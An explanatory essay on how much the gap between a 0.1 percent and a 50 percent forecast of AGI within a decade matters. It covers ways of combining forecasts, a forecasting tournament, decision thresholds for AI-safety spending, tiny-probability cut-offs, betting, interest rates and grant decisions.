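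The second commenter answered that AGI, unlike many fringe beliefs, wouldn't violate any known law of physics. The commenter added that even well-known skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun often give rough timelines of 20 years. If that means a 50 percent chance within 20 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance within ten years is about 29 percent. It could be much lower if they expect little progress at first, but for it to be as low as 0.1 percent, the yearly chance would have to rise very steeply later. The commenter admitted that it isn't obvious how much deference AGI forecasters deserve. A skeptic can reasonably defer to them less than to climate scientists, but a skeptic who forecasts 0.1 percent is hardly deferring to them at all.

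### Combining the two numbers

An observer who has no opinion about AGI may just want to combine the forecasts. Kelly accepts splitting the difference when someone knows the two opinions and nothing else. But there are several ways to split it, and they give very different answers:

Plain average of the probabilities: (0.5 + 0.001) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.25, or 25 percent

Geometric mean of the odds: √(1/1 × 1/999) ≈ 1/31.6, or about 3 percent

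The geometric mean is the halfway point in bits, about five from each forecast. When two forecasts are close together, the methods nearly agree. The gap opens up as one forecast approaches zero:

| One forecaster says 50%, the other says | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 1% |
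| 0% | 25% | 0% |

If one of two people says 50 percent, the plain average of their forecasts is at least 25 percent, however skeptical the other is. The geometric mean of the odds falls to zero if even one forecast is zero. If nine people say 0.1 percent and one says 50 percent, the plain average is about 5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.2 percent.

The plain average of the two estimates, about 25 percent, is correct if one forecaster has the right model of the world and the observer thinks it is equally likely to be either one. An observer who trusts the skeptic four times as much should use a weighted average, which gives about 10 percent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 50).

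The geometric mean makes more sense if both people are judging the strength of the same evidence and make random errors. If each is as likely to double the correct odds as to halve them, the errors tend to cancel when the observer averages their log odds. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists a weighted version of this method among the ways to get good forecasts from a crowd. But tournaments ask about specific events whose outcomes are soon known, so success there is limited evidence that the method works for AGI forecasts.

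New evidence also affects the two methods differently. Suppose both forecasters see a result that is four times more probable if AGI is near. Their estimates rise to 80 and 0.4 percent, with a plain average of 40 percent. If the observer instead averages the original estimates to get 25 percent and then applies the evidence, the answer is 57 percent. The answers differ because the result is also evidence about which forecaster to trust. The forecaster at 50 percent considered it about 2.5 times more probable than the skeptic did, so the observer should now give that forecaster's estimate more weight, which raises the average from 40 to 57 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 11 percent in either order.

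Neither method is right for two people who started from the same prior and then gathered independent evidence. In the example of the two ideal reasoners, the combined estimate could be 0.9 percent or 9 percent, depending on the prior. It matches the geometric mean only if they started at about 3 percent.

For this dispute, a weighted average of the probabilities seems the better choice, because the two sides mainly disagree about which picture of AI is correct rather than making random errors around a shared one. The average also depends less than the geometric mean on whether a skeptic says 0.1 or 0.01 percent, a distinction few people can make reliably. But it depends almost entirely on how much the observer trusts the higher forecast. If that forecast had been 30 percent instead of 50, the plain average would have fallen from 25 to 15 percent, and the geometric mean only from 3 to 2 percent.

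### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks tested whether discussion could bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. Participants first made forecasts privately, then discussed them in teams. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

The arguments changed few minds. According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview, the AI experts initially gave a 6 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end, the estimates were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but in odds it only narrowed from a factor of about 13 to about 8. Karger isn't sure the discussions caused even this change, because news about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts.

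In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the result would be puzzling if the participants had been careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. That is easier when a forecast is about the distant future, because nobody will soon face the embarrassment of being wrong. As evidence, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made long-range forecasts that were especially extreme, but short-range forecasts that were not. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

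That evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. People with different views of how the world works can sincerely agree about the next two years and disagree widely about the next eighty. The findings are also about the worried participants, so they don't show that the skeptics were looking for confirmation, although the skeptics hardly changed their estimates either.

The format may have made persuasion harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions instead of concentrating it on a few cruxes. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, other participants described slow written exchanges, hasty notes, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said that feedback often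 took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

Better conditions might have helped a little, but probably not much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, participants focused on AI for eight weeks and talked on video calls, but still ended far apart.

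Another possible reason is that people mistrust long arguments for dramatic conclusions. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the latest round of hype, and remembered that the internet had affected economic growth less than predicted. A person can fail to find the flaw in an argument and still have good reason to doubt it. Suppose skilled advocates could make a convincing case for AGI within ten years 90 percent of the time if it was coming, and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing a convincing case would then raise an estimate of 0.1 percent to only 0.15 percent, because the likelihood ratio is 1.5. But this is also a reason to discount persuasive arguments against AGI, and it doesn't justify ignoring evidence people can check for themselves, such as what an AI system has done.

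Social influence probably played a part too. One participant blamed strong team identities for making people stubborn. McCluskey had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people still thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. People who mainly talk to others who share their view rarely hear the best objections to it. This could also explain why the worried participants overestimated other people's concern.

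Some of the disagreement may come from broader views about how the world changes. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that skeptics tend to expect gradual change and see the world as resilient, while worried experts expect more sudden shifts. A few months of discussion about AI are unlikely to change these views.

When the tournament's results came out, Alexander had to decide how much to change his estimate. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, far above both groups' estimates. The arguments still seemed to him to support that number, but he would have wanted other people who disagreed with experts to defer to them. On Astral Codex Ten, he lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, still several times the experts' figure. He also considered acting on an estimate that took account of the experts while keeping his original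 one, so that other people wouldn't count the same opinions twice.

The same double counting could happen with AGI forecasts. Suppose nine skeptics each start at 0.1 percent, read the same forecast of 50 percent, and raise their estimates to 5 percent out of respect for its author. A newcomer might mistake these for nine independent estimates, even though one person's opinion raised them all. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other forecasters' views into account. Other people can then combine the independent estimates, while each forecaster uses the adjusted one to make decisions.

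## When both estimates recommend the same action

A forecaster deciding what to do about AGI usually needs to know only whether its probability is above the decision threshold, the point at which an action becomes worth taking. If 0.1 percent and 50 percent are both above the threshold, or both below it, the two forecasters will make the same choice.

### The threshold calculation

Suppose a program costs C. If AGI arrives within ten years, the program prevents losses of B, and otherwise it does nothing. With p as the chance of AGI, the program is worth funding when:

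p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B

If the program costs $100 million and would prevent $1 trillion in losses, the threshold for funding it is a 0.01 percent chance of AGI. The expected benefit is $1 billion for the forecaster at 0.1 percent and $500 billion for the forecaster at 50 percent, so both should fund it. If the program instead costs $100 billion, the threshold is 10 percent and only the forecaster at 50 percent should fund it.

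| Cost of preventing a $1 trillion loss | Threshold | Forecaster at 0.1% | Forecaster at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01% | Funds it | Funds it |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Breaks even | Funds it |
| $100 billion | 10% | Rejects it | Funds it |
| $600 billion | 60% | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The two estimates lead to different decisions only for programs that cost between $1 billion and $500 billion. The forum commenter who put the chance of AGI at much less than 0.01 percent would reject all four.

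The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that the program is sure to work and that the money has no better use. If the program had a 1 in 20 chance of working, the threshold for the $100 million version would rise to 0.2 percent, and the skeptic would turn it down. The example also ignores any benefits the program would have even without AGI, such as better computer security, which would lower the threshold. And it treats every dollar as equally valuable, although losing everything is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

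### The argument from a 1 percent chance

Some people argue that the stakes are high enough for even a small probability to justify action. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so reasonable people should give it at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years. Chappell adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

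A skeptic who puts the chance at 0.1 percent rejects the 1 percent premise but may still have to accept some of the conclusion. Any precaution whose expected benefit is more than ten times its cost at 1 percent is also worth taking at 0.1 percent. David Mathers, a commenter, made a rough calculation from a 25 percent chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is 2.5 percent per decade if split evenly. Mathers then divided the next decade's share by five and thought the remaining 0.5 percent was still worth worrying about.

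The size of the danger matters as much as the date. Another commenter guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years was 1 in 10 million, and supported some research and precautions but saw no urgent need for more.

In the October 2025 debate with Bouchard, Steven Byrnes argued against delaying preparation for AGI until just enough years remain to complete it. He called this a terrible plan because nobody will know how many years preparation takes, or how many remain, until it is too late. In his view, there is useful work to do now, and people should already have been doing more of it in 1995. He also guessed that once a new approach looked impressive enough to alarm Bouchard, AGI would be at most two years away.

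Bouchard replied that the post had been about when AGI would arrive, and that an argument for preparing 50 or 100 years ahead wouldn't depend on whether AGI was likely by 2032. This is correct, so a forecast of 0.1 percent doesn't by itself show that preparation is premature. But Bouchard doubted that anyone could defend a particular plan without knowing what kind of AI they were preparing for.

### Objections to acting now

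A commenter called fergusq developed that doubt in reply to Chappell, and said it would hold even if AGI had a 1 percent chance of arriving within the decade. Fergusq argued that researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist, so most safety research is about side issues. Fergusq also thought governments couldn't write sensible rules for the technology, short of banning AI research altogether.

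Someone who holds this view has two reasons to spend less. If language models can't lead to AGI, AGI is less likely to arrive soon, and if it does arrive soon, research on making language models safe is less likely to help. In the two-route example, a new approach accounted for about half of the skeptic's 0.1 percent chance of AGI, but only 16 percent of the other forecaster's 50 percent chance. Safety work that applies only to language models wouldn't help in those cases, which doubles the skeptic's threshold but raises the other forecaster's by less than a fifth.

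Byrnes's own work is a partial answer. After Yann LeCun published a research plan for human-level AI in 2022, Byrnes argued in a response that it had an unsolved safety problem. People can examine a design before anyone has made it work, although most of that effort is wasted if the design never works.

fergusq also argued that AI risk isn't neglected, since companies, universities and some governments already work on it. The economist Charles Jones disagrees. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The total matters less than what the next dollar would accomplish, and that can be a lot even in a field that already has money.

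Precautions can also do harm. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argued that proposals for an arms race with China, sabotage of rival AI projects and air strikes on data centers probably raise the risk of catastrophe. Another noted that people worried about AI have funded both an organization that became a commercial AI developer and campaigns to stop AI development. At least one of these funding decisions was probably a mistake.

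The threshold formula can include the chance that a program does harm. If the $100 million program has a 60 percent chance of preventing the $1 trillion loss and a 40 percent chance of causing an equal one, its net benefit is 20 percent of what it would be if it were certain to prevent the loss. The threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, and both forecasters still fund it. If the chances are 52 and 48 percent, the threshold is 0.25 percent and the skeptic refuses. A forecaster with a low estimate therefore needs more confidence that a program helps before funding it.

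### Budgets and priorities

The last objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. At 0.1 percent, the $100 million program returns ten dollars per dollar spent, and at 50 percent it returns 5,000. If a pandemic program returns 50 dollars per dollar spent, the skeptic should fund that first, even though the AI program easily passes the threshold.

Most funders divide their money among several causes. If each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good, spending x dollars does w × ln(x) of good, where the weight w combines the chance that the problem arises, how bad it would be and how much spending helps. The next dollar adds w ÷ x. The best division makes this amount equal for every cause, so spending on each is proportional to its weight. Lowering the chance of AGI from 50 to 0.1 percent divides AGI's weight by 500.

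If a foundation with $100 million would give a 50 percent chance of AGI as much weight as all its other causes combined, it should spend $50 million on AGI. At 0.1 percent, AGI has 1/500 of that weight and gets one part in 501, or about $200,000. The foundation funds work on AGI in both cases, but the larger amount can pay for a research institute and the smaller for one or two researchers. If the stakes were 500 times higher, AGI's share would be 99.8 percent at the higher estimate and 50 percent at the lower. A skeptic could therefore reasonably give AGI half the budget, but only if they believe the stakes are enormous.

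The ranking of causes can reverse too. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists estimates of existential risk, including Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 300 per decade. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale, the risk from AGI this decade is 1 in 20 under the 50 percent estimate and 1 in 10,000 under the 0.1 percent estimate. AGI is then about 15 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics under the first, and pandemics are about 34 times as dangerous as AGI under the second. But estimates of pandemic risk also vary widely, and the lowest in Kosonen's list is 1 in 600,000 per century. Anyone who accepts that figure should rank AGI first even at 0.1 percent. A funder comparing AGI with nuclear war also has to compare two disputed estimates.

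The two forecasters differ even more sharply under a model of government spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates the share of GDP a country should spend each year to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, counting only people alive today. That share is 15.8 percent if the risk over about a decade is 1 percent, 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and zero if it is 0.1 percent.

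In Jones's equations, spending falls to zero when the risk drops to about 0.24 percent. A person who gives AGI a 50 percent chance should therefore spend something if they think AGI, once built, would have more than about a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. A person at 0.1 percent should spend nothing, even if they are certain that AGI would kill everyone.

That conclusion depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Jones assumes that money can remove only half of the danger, and that spending a year's GDP would remove only half of that. If cheaper measures exist, the skeptic should pay for some. Jones notes that US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. If AGI has a 0.1 percent chance of arriving and would then have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 0.01 percent risk. Removing that risk would be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340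 billion for the United States. A measure that removed 1 percent of the danger would be worth $3.4 billion.

### Timing, careers and halting development

A funder can also invest the money and spend it later. At a 5 percent annual return, $100 million grows to $163 million in ten years. If a dollar will do as much good then as now, waiting is worthwhile unless AGI has more than a 39 percent chance of arriving within those ten years (1 − 1/1.63). On that assumption, the forecaster at 0.1 percent should wait and the one at 50 percent should spend now. Byrnes's argument is a reason to doubt that a dollar will do as much good later, because research that takes 20 years can't be finished in time if it starts when AGI is two years away.

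Careers are harder to divide than budgets because most people can pursue only one at a time. A student who gives AGI a constant 6.7 percent chance per year has a 29 percent chance of seeing it arrive before they finish a five-year doctorate. They might prefer a job where they can contribute within months, unless the doctorate would make them much more useful. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance is 0.05 percent, which a student can ignore when deciding whether to do the doctorate. A student with this lower estimate has more reason to ask whether to work on AGI at all.

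Stopping the development of advanced AI would give up more than any other precaution. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Jones calculates that people who value each doubling of their income equally should accept up to a 33 percent risk of extinction. For people who value each further doubling less, the limit is 2 percent or less. But if the AI would also halve death rates, this second group should accept a risk of about 25 percent.

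The chance that AGI arrives doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the benefits and the danger. Two people who both put the chance at 50 percent can therefore disagree about whether to halt. The chance does affect the decision to halt, however, because a halt would also give up the benefits of AI that never becomes AGI, such as help with medical research. Suppose those benefits are worth $10 trillion over a decade, and preventing AGI would be worth a net $50 trillion if it would otherwise arrive. Halting then makes sense only if the chance of AGI is above 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would expect a halt to lose $10 trillion and gain only $50 billion.

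### Beliefs about later decades

The ten-year figures exaggerate the disagreement about work that stays useful for longer. Take two forecasters who both give an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100, but who give 0.1 and 50 percent by the end of 2036. If the yearly chance is constant after 2036, they give AGI these chances of arriving by the end of 2066, within a forty-year career:

Skeptic: 1 − 0.999 × 0.975^30 ≈ 53 percent

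Other forecaster: 1 − 0.5 × 0.986^30 ≈ 67 percent

The gap between the two estimates falls from ten bits to less than one. Both forecasters have good reason to train researchers, build institutions and study problems that any AGI would raise. They can still disagree about work tied to today's systems, because those systems may be obsolete by 2060.

A skeptic who expects the yearly chance to remain at 0.01 percent would put the chance by 2066 at only 0.4 percent. So whether a person should support long-run work depends little on their forecast for this decade and more on their forecast for the rest of the century.

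Some preparation is worthwhile even without AGI. *Preparing despite uncertainty the grand challenges of AI*, a forum post addressed to people with longer timelines, argues that current and near-future systems will still change government, the economy and security. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away can support rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks for that reason alone.

### Very small probabilities

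Multiplying a small chance by an enormous benefit can lead to absurd choices. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises someone a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in exchange for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that the expected benefit may still exceed the price, and the stranger can promise more if it doesn't.

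To avoid this, some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a cut-off. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Kosonen describes three suggested cut-offs, the first two from the 18th century. The table compares them with a 0.1 percent chance of AGI and with Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets:

| Probability | Where it comes from | How many times larger 0.1% is |
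|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's cut-off: the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day | 10 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's cut-off: how much more likely a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | 145 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Ord's estimate of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next 100 years | 1,000 |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's cut-off: roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row | 2 trillion |

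A chance of 0.1 percent is above all of these, and people routinely guard against smaller risks. Drivers wear seat belts on trips that have far less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them. NASA tracks asteroids and in 2022 crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether it could change its path, though part of the reason is the threat from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city. The $100 million program passes at 0.1 percent because the $1 trillion at stake is 10,000 times its cost, so the case for it doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

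Kosonen holds that nobody should ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But the chance of a catastrophe is smaller than the chance of AGI. A skeptic who gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance of arriving this decade, and a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic if it does, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, which is exactly Buffon's cut-off.

The chance of making a difference is smaller still. Suppose $1 billion of research would remove 1 percent of the danger. At 50 percent, the research has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and at 0.1 percent it has a 1 in a million chance. Under Buffon's rule, the first forecaster would count this benefit and the second would ignore it. For someone who donates $1,000 of the billion, the chances are roughly 1 in 2 billion and 1 in a trillion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore both chances, so the worry about tiny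 probabilities applies to individual donors even at 50 percent.

One response is to consider what all the donors can achieve together. If each donor dismisses their own effect as too small to count, the group will do nothing about a danger that every member takes seriously. A *Summary* of Kosonen's chapter conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Even that reduction is below Buffon's cut-off, though it is above Condorcet's.

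The effect of a cut-off also depends on how people describe the outcomes. Split over the 3,650 days of the decade, a 0.1 percent chance of AGI is about 1 in 3.7 million per day, which Buffon would ignore. A 50 percent chance is about 1 in 7,300 per day, which he would count, but splitting it by the hour puts it below his cut-off too. Ignoring a 50 percent chance of AGI for this reason would be absurd, so the rule needs some way to group outcomes.

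Giving up cut-offs has a drawback too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a trilemma. A person who is certain to live 100 more years is repeatedly offered a much longer life at slightly lower odds. Each trade looks good, but after enough of them the person has given up the 100 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life. To avoid this, they must refuse a trade that looks good, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

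Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason to treat some small probabilities as zero. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to support any definite figure for a very unlikely event. Some forecasts of 0.1 percent may rest on evidence this coarse, but such forecasts could be too low as well as too high. A skeptic therefore needs good grounds for ruling out 1 percent before rounding down to zero.

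## Why the gap matters when the action is the same

A reader of Tobias Baumann's 2018 post called a difference in probability "rather meaningless" unless it changes what people do. The reader asked whether people should ignore an asteroid with a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth but do everything to stop one with a 10 percent chance.

Another commenter replied that the probability has to matter at some point, since nobody should treat a 0.01 percent chance and a 90 percent chance alike. The first reader accepted this but still wanted an example of an AI strategy that made sense at 10 percent and not at 1 percent. The reader also knew of no public strategy that would help within ten years, whatever the probability.

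That is a fair challenge, because people who already know what they are going to do could do it instead of spending time arguing about forecasts.

### A bet that separates the two forecasters

One reply comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 argument treats a person's degree of belief as the price at which they would buy or sell a gamble (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2019, *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*). Suppose a ticket costs 10 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years. A forecaster who puts the chance at 50 percent values the ticket at 50 cents and would buy it, while one who puts the chance at 0.1 percent values it at a tenth of a cent and would sell it.

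Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives within a decade. At any price between a tenth of a cent and 50 cents, someone who puts the chance at 50 percent would buy it and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would not. Any two people with different credences would disagree in this way at some price, even if they agree on every decision they actually face.

Nobody knows in advance which decisions will come up. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain and may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet. The less accurate their estimate is, the more likely they are to choose wrongly. Levinstein uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to show that averaging the losses over all these possible decisions produces the kind of scoring rule used to grade forecasts.

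The ticket shows how this works. Suppose every price from 0 to $1 is equally likely, and a person with credence c buys whenever the price is below c. Their average loss, in dollars, compared with someone who knows what will happen, is:

If AGI does not arrive (they bought worthless tickets): c² ÷ 2

If AGI arrives (they turned down winning tickets): (1 − c)² ÷ 2

The forecaster at 0.1 percent loses 50 cents on average if AGI arrives and almost nothing if it doesn't, while the forecaster at 50 percent loses 12.5 cents either way. These losses are half the Brier scores. A person who expects many choices to depend on very small or very large probabilities should use a scoring rule closer to the log score.

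Real bets on AGI are hard to interpret, partly because AGI may change what money is worth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Pricing Transformative AI* that human extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on asset prices, because in both cases it no longer matters what anyone owns. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives within a decade. A forecaster who puts the chance at 50 percent should pay up to 50 cents for it if a dollar would keep its value, but only 10 cents if AGI would make a dollar worth a fifth as much to them. If AGI would make money worthless, they should refuse the ticket at any price, as a skeptic would.

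A skeptic who sells the ticket for 10 cents must set aside another 90 cents for ten years to guarantee the payment. Even if they win, they earn only about 1.1 percent a year, less than a government bond pays.

The two could instead agree that the skeptic pays $100 now and gets back $180 in ten years if AGI has not arrived. The forecaster at 50 percent expects to repay $90 on average and can spend the $100 before AGI arrives. The skeptic expects to earn about 6 percent a year but has to trust the other person to pay a decade later. They still need someone to judge whether AGI has arrived.

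### Accuracy for its own sake

Some philosophers think accurate beliefs are valuable even if nobody acts on them. In *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, Siscoe traces this line of research to a 1998 article by the philosopher James Joyce, who argued that if a person's credences break the rules of probability, some other set of credences is more accurate whatever happens.

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that AGI will arrive within ten years and a 60 percent chance that it won't. The Brier scores of the two credences add up to 0.61 if AGI arrives and 0.41 if it doesn't. Credences of 45 and 55 percent would score 0.605 and 0.405, which is lower and therefore better in both cases. The argument doesn't depend on betting or any other practical decision.

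Richard Pettigrew goes further and calls accuracy the "only fundamental epistemic virtue". On this view, other good qualities of beliefs are valuable only because they promote accuracy. The gap between 0.1 and 50 percent then matters even if both forecasters act the same way all their lives, because one of them will turn out to be much further from the truth. We can't use Joyce's argument to tell which one, since both forecasts obey the rules of probability.

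Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler doubt that anyone can measure accuracy this way without relying on people's preferences. "Distance from the truth" may be only a metaphor, like saying that two people's views are miles apart. Putting credences and truth on the same scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. Someone could put colors and musical notes on one scale, but that wouldn't make red closer to middle C than to blue.

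Levinstein shows that the choice of measure also needs a justification. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. The simplest measure of inaccuracy adds up the distances between each credence and the truth. By this measure, a person who gives each color a one-third chance has a total error of 4/3, while a person who gives every color a zero chance, which is absurd, has a total error of only 1. Supporters of accuracy have to exclude this measure, but it is hard to justify doing so on grounds of accuracy alone. Levinstein argues that the acceptable measures are those that reflect how well a credence would guide decisions.

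Even if accuracy is valuable in itself, that doesn't explain why AGI deserves special attention. Siscoe notes that the usual way of scoring beliefs gives trivial truths the same credit as important ones. By that measure, a mistake about AGI is no worse than an equally large mistake about who won a village chess match in 1931. One important difference is that many other beliefs depend on whether AGI is coming.

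### Interest rates, savings and schooling

A person's forecast for AGI affects what they should expect of the economy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if people expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

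Andrews and Farboodi's model gives a sense of the size. If money has a probability p of becoming irrelevant within ten years, and nothing else changes, the yearly interest rate on a ten-year loan should rise by about:

1 ÷ (1 − p)^(1/10) − 1

If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and would certainly make money irrelevant, the rate should rise by 7.2 percentage points. If AGI would have only a one in ten chance of making money irrelevant, the combined chance, p, is 5 percent and the rate should rise by 0.5 points. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance of arriving, the rise is at most 0.01 points.

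Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a forum post, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded from the low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Someone who expected transformative AI within ten years had to accept that the markets were badly wrong or find a fault in the argument.

Rates have risen since then. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the real yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds at 3.05 percent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. But Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) reports big jumps in real yields after the US tariff announcements and the start of the Iran war, so the rise may have little to do with AI.

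News about AI seems to push interest rates down. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural interest rate, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around major AI releases, the four estimates they used fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

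Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern when they studied 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely, and either would be a strange reaction to faster progress in AI.

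Several other explanations are possible. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors expect AI to raise growth, which makes US government debt safer and so lowers its yield. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025) argues that if AI leads to much better products, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later, which is a reason to save more. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much automated labor it controls. This also makes wealth more valuable, although interest rates in the model still rise. Another critic doubts that people who fear extinction would spend everything, because they may plan for the futures in which they survive.

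Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Michael Barr expects a higher rate, while the views of Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, imply a lower one.

Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but a person's AGI forecast still limits what they can consistently believe about rates. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent and sees nothing odd about today's bond prices needs an explanation like Decker's, or must expect AGI to change the economy slowly, while a skeptic needs no special explanation.

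The same is true of schooling. Suppose a four-year course costs $120,000, including lost pay, and then raises a person's earnings by $10,000 a year for 30 years, unless AGI arrives and makes the skill worthless. Ignoring interest and assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the expected extra earnings are about $299,000 for the forecaster at 0.1 percent and $92,000, less than the course costs, for the one at 50 percent. A parent who says 50 percent but never doubts that the course will pay off may not believe that estimate, or may expect AGI not to affect wages. Parents could learn something by asking which is true, even if they have no say in AI policy.

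### Agreement that may not last

People can support the same action for different reasons, and their agreement can end when circumstances change. Suppose two trustees of a foundation vote for a $5 million grant to an AI security institute. Both think its training courses are worth $6 million, with or without AGI, and that its research would be worth $1 billion if AGI arrived within ten years. They differ only in their forecasts:

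| What happens | Value to trustee at 0.1% | Value to trustee at 50% | Who supports the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original proposal, at $5 million | $7 million | $506 million | Both |
| The cost rises to $20 million | $7 million | $506 million | Only the trustee at 50% |
| The institute drops its courses | $1 million | $500 million | Only the trustee at 50% |
| The research turns out to be useless | $6 million | $6 million | Both |
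| The cost rises to $15 million, and news appears that is ten times more probable if AGI is near | $16 million | $915 million | Both |

The minutes of the first meeting would show a unanimous vote, and the institute might reasonably expect the foundation's support to continue. But one trustee is mainly paying for the courses and the other almost entirely for the research. If they had compared forecasts before voting, they would have known that they would disagree if the institute dropped the courses, and could have made the courses a condition of the grant.

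### Mistakes that affect other forecasts

Two people who study much the same evidence and end up ten bits apart may have started from very different assumptions. But at least one of them may well be reasoning badly, and that person probably uses the same methods on other questions.

An analyst who gets 0.1 percent for AGI by treating ten closely connected steps as independent will probably make the same mistake when forecasting a new vaccine or a fusion power plant. Another analyst who gets 50 percent by extending a growth curve might be far too optimistic about the price of clean hydrogen, as the experts were in the 2022 tournament. A foundation that relies on either analyst should want to know whose method is wrong, even if both recommend the same AI grant.

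A commenter on Bouchard's October 2025 post drew a related distinction between two criticisms that could be read into it. One was that effective altruists had misjudged their priorities, because the dangers of AGI were too remote to justify so much attention. The other was that their standards of reasoning about AI had declined since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The commenter pointed out that these call for different responses. Funders should move money to other causes if only the first criticism is right. If only the second is right, the money may be going to the right places, but people should demand better arguments.

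Bouchard replied that there was no need to choose, because both were reasons to examine the claims about AI more strictly. If effective altruists discarded the weak work and began again, they might arrive at the same estimates and spending, but Bouchard argued that people who rely on bad evidence can't know what they would believe without it.

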